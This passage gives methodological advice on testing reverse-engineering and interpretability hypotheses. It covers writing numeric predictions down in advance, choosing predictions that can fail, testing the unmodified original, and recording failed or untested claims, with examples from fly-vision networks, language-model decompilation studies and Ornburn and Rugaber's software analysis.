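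1. **Write the prediction down first, with a number in it.** Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeating brightness gradients. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly networks would respond in the fly's direction, at no less than 10% of the strength of their response to real movement, and that reversing the pattern would reverse the response. Three networks met the criterion for each version of the pattern, and none met it for both. With the threshold already on paper, the result could only count as a failure. Dhawan didn't lodge the predictions with anyone outside the project, so readers have to trust that they came first. A dated copy with a colleague would fix that.

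2. **Choose a prediction that fails if the reconstruction is wrong.** It helps to write beside it what the original would do if the reconstruction were mistaken. If the two are the same, as they are for a length of 65 in `copy_name` or for the direct effect of A on B in a chain of features, the tester needs a different prediction.

3. **Test on the unmodified original.** For a program, this means the same file, with no patches, receiving its input by the ordinary route. An intervention on a network always changes something, so the nearest equivalent is to keep the original weights and let the original layers compute everything after the change. An edited prompt needs no internal change at all. If a patch or a forced branch is unavoidable, the claim should cover only the modified version.

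4. **Record the failures and the claims that nobody tested.** Asjad registered six hypotheses about how language models clean up decompiled code, and confirmed none. The data refuted one. Three became untestable because a measuring tool couldn't tell good output from bad, and two stayed undecided because there were too few examples. Reporting the three as "no effect found" would have misled readers, since the tool couldn't have found an effect. SymDec's separate result for an unfinished search prevents the same mistake.

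After a prediction fails, the analyst still has to work out what to change. In *Reverse Engineering*, Ornburn and Rugaber faced this problem when they compared the design they expected in a telephone company's software with the code. They found that the benefit of a disciplined method came when the two didn't match, because the mismatch led them to the parts that were hard to understand.

They resolved such conflicts by revising their picture of what the software did, correcting a fault in the code, or concluding that the program did the expected thing in an unexpected way. Sometimes they kept the original hypothesis and noted that other design decisions had hidden the evidence for it.

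That last option needs the most care. Researchers use it when they blame compensation for a missing effect, and analysts use it when they decide that malware stayed inactive because it detected the debugger. Either may be right, but this kind of explanation can be used to defend any claim against any result, so it should come with a prediction that can be tested. If a second feature compensates for the first, removing both should change the output. If the malware detected the debugger, it should behave differently on a machine without one. Until someone runs that test, the claim belongs on the untested list.
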